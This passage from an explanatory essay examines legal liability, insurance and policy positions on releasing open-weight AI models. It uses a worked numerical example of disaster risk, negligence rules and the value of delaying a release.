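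Liability does little to prevent a disaster of this size. A developer with assets of 100 can lose no more than 100, so its expected payment is 0.1 a year. If a funder covers the filtering, the developer still gains 0.4 on net and releases the model. Shavell calls this the judgment-proof problem. The problem is smaller for ETH Zurich, which is backed by the Swiss federal government.

Insurance doesn't fully solve this problem. In Shavell's example, someone with $10,000 who insures against a $100,000 claim is paying to cover $90,000 of losses they couldn't have paid themselves, so people with few assets tend to buy too little cover. The state could make insurance compulsory, but a fair premium for the disaster would be 50 a year. The developer can't afford that and would rightly withhold the model. If the risk of disaster were removed, compulsory cover for the remaining ordinary harm would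 cost 3 a year. The developer couldn't afford that either, and society would lose a good model unless someone else paid the premium.

Insurers also need to see how careful their customers are. They could check how a fully open model's training data was filtered, because the data is public, but they couldn't check what people do with private copies. They also lack the decades of claims needed to estimate the risk of a 1 in 1,000 disaster. Shavell's other remedies include holding a richer party liable if it has some control over the risk, and barring anyone with too few assets from the activity, though a bar would exclude many small teams whose models are worth having.

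### An open developer in an American court

US law already imposes a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property. According to Lawfare, this duty covers how AI companies develop, store and release their models, and they owe it to everyone they foreseeably put at risk. A developer can be liable for negligence even if it has no contract with the victim.

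In the example, the filter costs 1 and prevents harm of 2, so leaving it out looks careless. But an injured person must also show that the carelessness caused the injury, traditionally with a probability above 50 per cent. The filter would have prevented half of the private-copy harm of 4. If nobody can tell which injuries it would have prevented, the probability is exactly 50 per cent for each victim, and a careless developer pays nothing. A careless deployer pays for all 6 of the hosted harm, because guards would have prevented five-sixths of it. Some courts have instead awarded damages in proportion to the probability. The developer would then pay 2 for leaving out the filter, so adding it would be worthwhile.

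Nobel and colleagues describe several more defences. US law generally bars negligence claims for purely financial losses, so a migration applicant who lost only money because of a mistranslation would probably get nothing. Open licences disclaim liability. The developer can also argue that somebody else chose how to use the model, which makes the developer too remote from the injury, and that users could remove any safeguard. Nobel and colleagues conclude that publishing dangerous weights, the most irreversible kind of openness, may carry the least legal risk.

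Openness about safety can increase a developer's legal risk, because test results and internal records give an injured person evidence of what the developer knew. The Apertus team published its tests of versions without refusals, and a lawyer could use them to show that the team expected people to remove the refusals. A developer that never ran such tests would be harder to sue. But a court could still find that failing to test was careless, especially if careful developers commonly do the testing of altered versions that Tse and colleagues recommend.

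American product liability is "strict" in name, but for faulty designs and missing warnings it has moved close to negligence. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains that the injured person must show that the manufacturer could reasonably have designed the product differently or that it failed to give an adequate warning. A filtered model might count as such a design. But these rules were made for commercial products, and Ramakrishnan lists open-source release as one of the limits on their scope.

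Ramakrishnan favours negligence for the most capable models. An abstract on The ALI Adviser gives two relevant reasons: negligence can reach open releases, and it gives more weight to benefits that go to other people. In the example, a court that counted only the developer's benefit of 0.5 would find any release hard to justify, while one that counted the full benefit of 30 could find the release reasonable and still fault the missing filter. The drawback is that victims bear the remaining harm of 3 if everyone takes reasonable care.

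When several parties are careless, a court may have to divide the damages. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) describes a 2026 Colorado law that divides fault between developers and deployers in certain discrimination cases involving automated decisions. The paper also cites research by Best and Donohue that suggests some jurors choose percentages of fault with the payment in mind. Juries were less likely to put a victim's share above half in states where victims who are mostly at fault get nothing than in states without such a cut-off.

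Nobel and colleagues want rules that penalise the reckless release of high-risk components and protect developers who publish information for auditors. They also consider making hosts liable for misuse they could have foreseen and prevented, and requiring users to read the available safety information before relying on a model. They worry that each of these measures could go too far, particularly for community projects with no insurance or money for lawyers.

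### Three positions on release

In a July 2026 statement published by Anthropic, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wants mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Like the review MacCarthy wants, the tests would take place while the developer can still withhold the weights, and requiring them doesn't presuppose that open models are too dangerous.

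Anthropic sells access to closed models, so critics suspect its motives. Fortune (2026) reports that the investor David Sacks accuses Amodei of seeking "regulatory capture", meaning rules so strict that only Anthropic could easily comply. In his statement, Amodei partly answers this by welcoming proposals to exempt less capable models, including those from start-ups and universities. Such an exemption would probably cover Apertus.

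*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes tighter control by making a model's openness depend on how safe its developer can show it to be. Most models could stay open. Developers would offer more dangerous but scientifically useful models only to approved researchers, much as UK Biobank does with medical data, or let people use them without releasing the weights. Some models might never become open.

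They make this case because release is permanent and developers now set their own standards. Özcan and colleagues note that Anthropic flagged a possible risk of weapons misuse in its closed model Opus 4, while DeepSeek published an open model that scored higher on general benchmarks. The comparison shows that one company's caution can achieve very little, though it doesn't prove that DeepSeek's model was unsafe, because the benchmarks didn't measure that risk. In a shorter article, *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, they say that unless standards improve, each new release is "another uncontrolled experiment on the public".

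*Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues for open release by default. It argues that governments should restrict a model only if there is good evidence of an unacceptable risk that they can't reduce in a less burdensome way. Banks, security firms and sellers of dangerous materials can all help prevent harm, so a developer's safeguards don't have to prevent all of it. The article also warns that uncertain liability hurts open developers most, which fits the worked example. A closed developer that captured 10 of the 30 could pay for the filter and the remaining harm and still profit. If only closed companies can afford to offer the best models, everyone else has to rent them, which the article calls "digital feudalism".

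These positions are closer than they sound. Even the AI Frontiers article would accept mandatory outside testing before release if it proved necessary, along with a written explanation of the decision. They differ mainly on whether a poor or inconclusive test result should stop the release.

Part of that disagreement is about facts. In August 2025 the AI Frontiers article said that the best models gave bad actors a negligible advantage. Britain's cyber agency found that AI has made cyberattacks faster and cheaper, which makes that view harder to defend now. Özcan and colleagues reply that waiting for clear evidence of harm could be a serious mistake.

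The two sides also disagree about whether open models help attackers or defenders more. The industry letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), argues that defenders need models as capable as those the attackers use, and that many teams will find more weaknesses than a few companies can. Amodei doubts that this holds for biology, where an attacker might produce a dangerous virus quickly but a defence could take years. Both could be right about different dangers. Research could help settle whether a restriction would reduce misuse or just move it to another model. Amodei accepts that testing would have to include China to be effective.

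People disagree about which principle should guide decisions made before anyone knows the answers. Suppose the yearly chance of disaster in the example is either 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000, and the two are equally likely. Releasing the model brings an expected loss of 25.5 a year in the first case and an expected gain of 19.5 in the second, for an average loss of 3. If a year of testing could reveal the true figure, the developer could release the model only if the risk were the lower one, and the average gain after the test would be 9.75 a year. Delay is worthwhile here because a developer can publish weights later but can't take them back.

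The result would be different if the test couldn't distinguish the two cases, because a developer might wait for years and learn nothing. Özcan and colleagues would keep the weights restricted until the developer had credible evidence of safety. The AI Frontiers article would put the burden of proof on the government that wanted the restriction. More data can narrow the estimates, but it can't settle who should bear the consequences of the remaining uncertainty.

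They also weigh losses differently. The AI Frontiers article emphasises the businesses and public agencies that would lose access to a useful model, while Özcan and colleagues emphasise the people exposed to a risk they never accepted. If only the totals matter, a net benefit of 24.5 is enough to justify the release. Under Fletcher's principle, the people who suffer the remaining harm of 3 may still have a claim to compensation, even if the developer and deployers took every worthwhile precaution.
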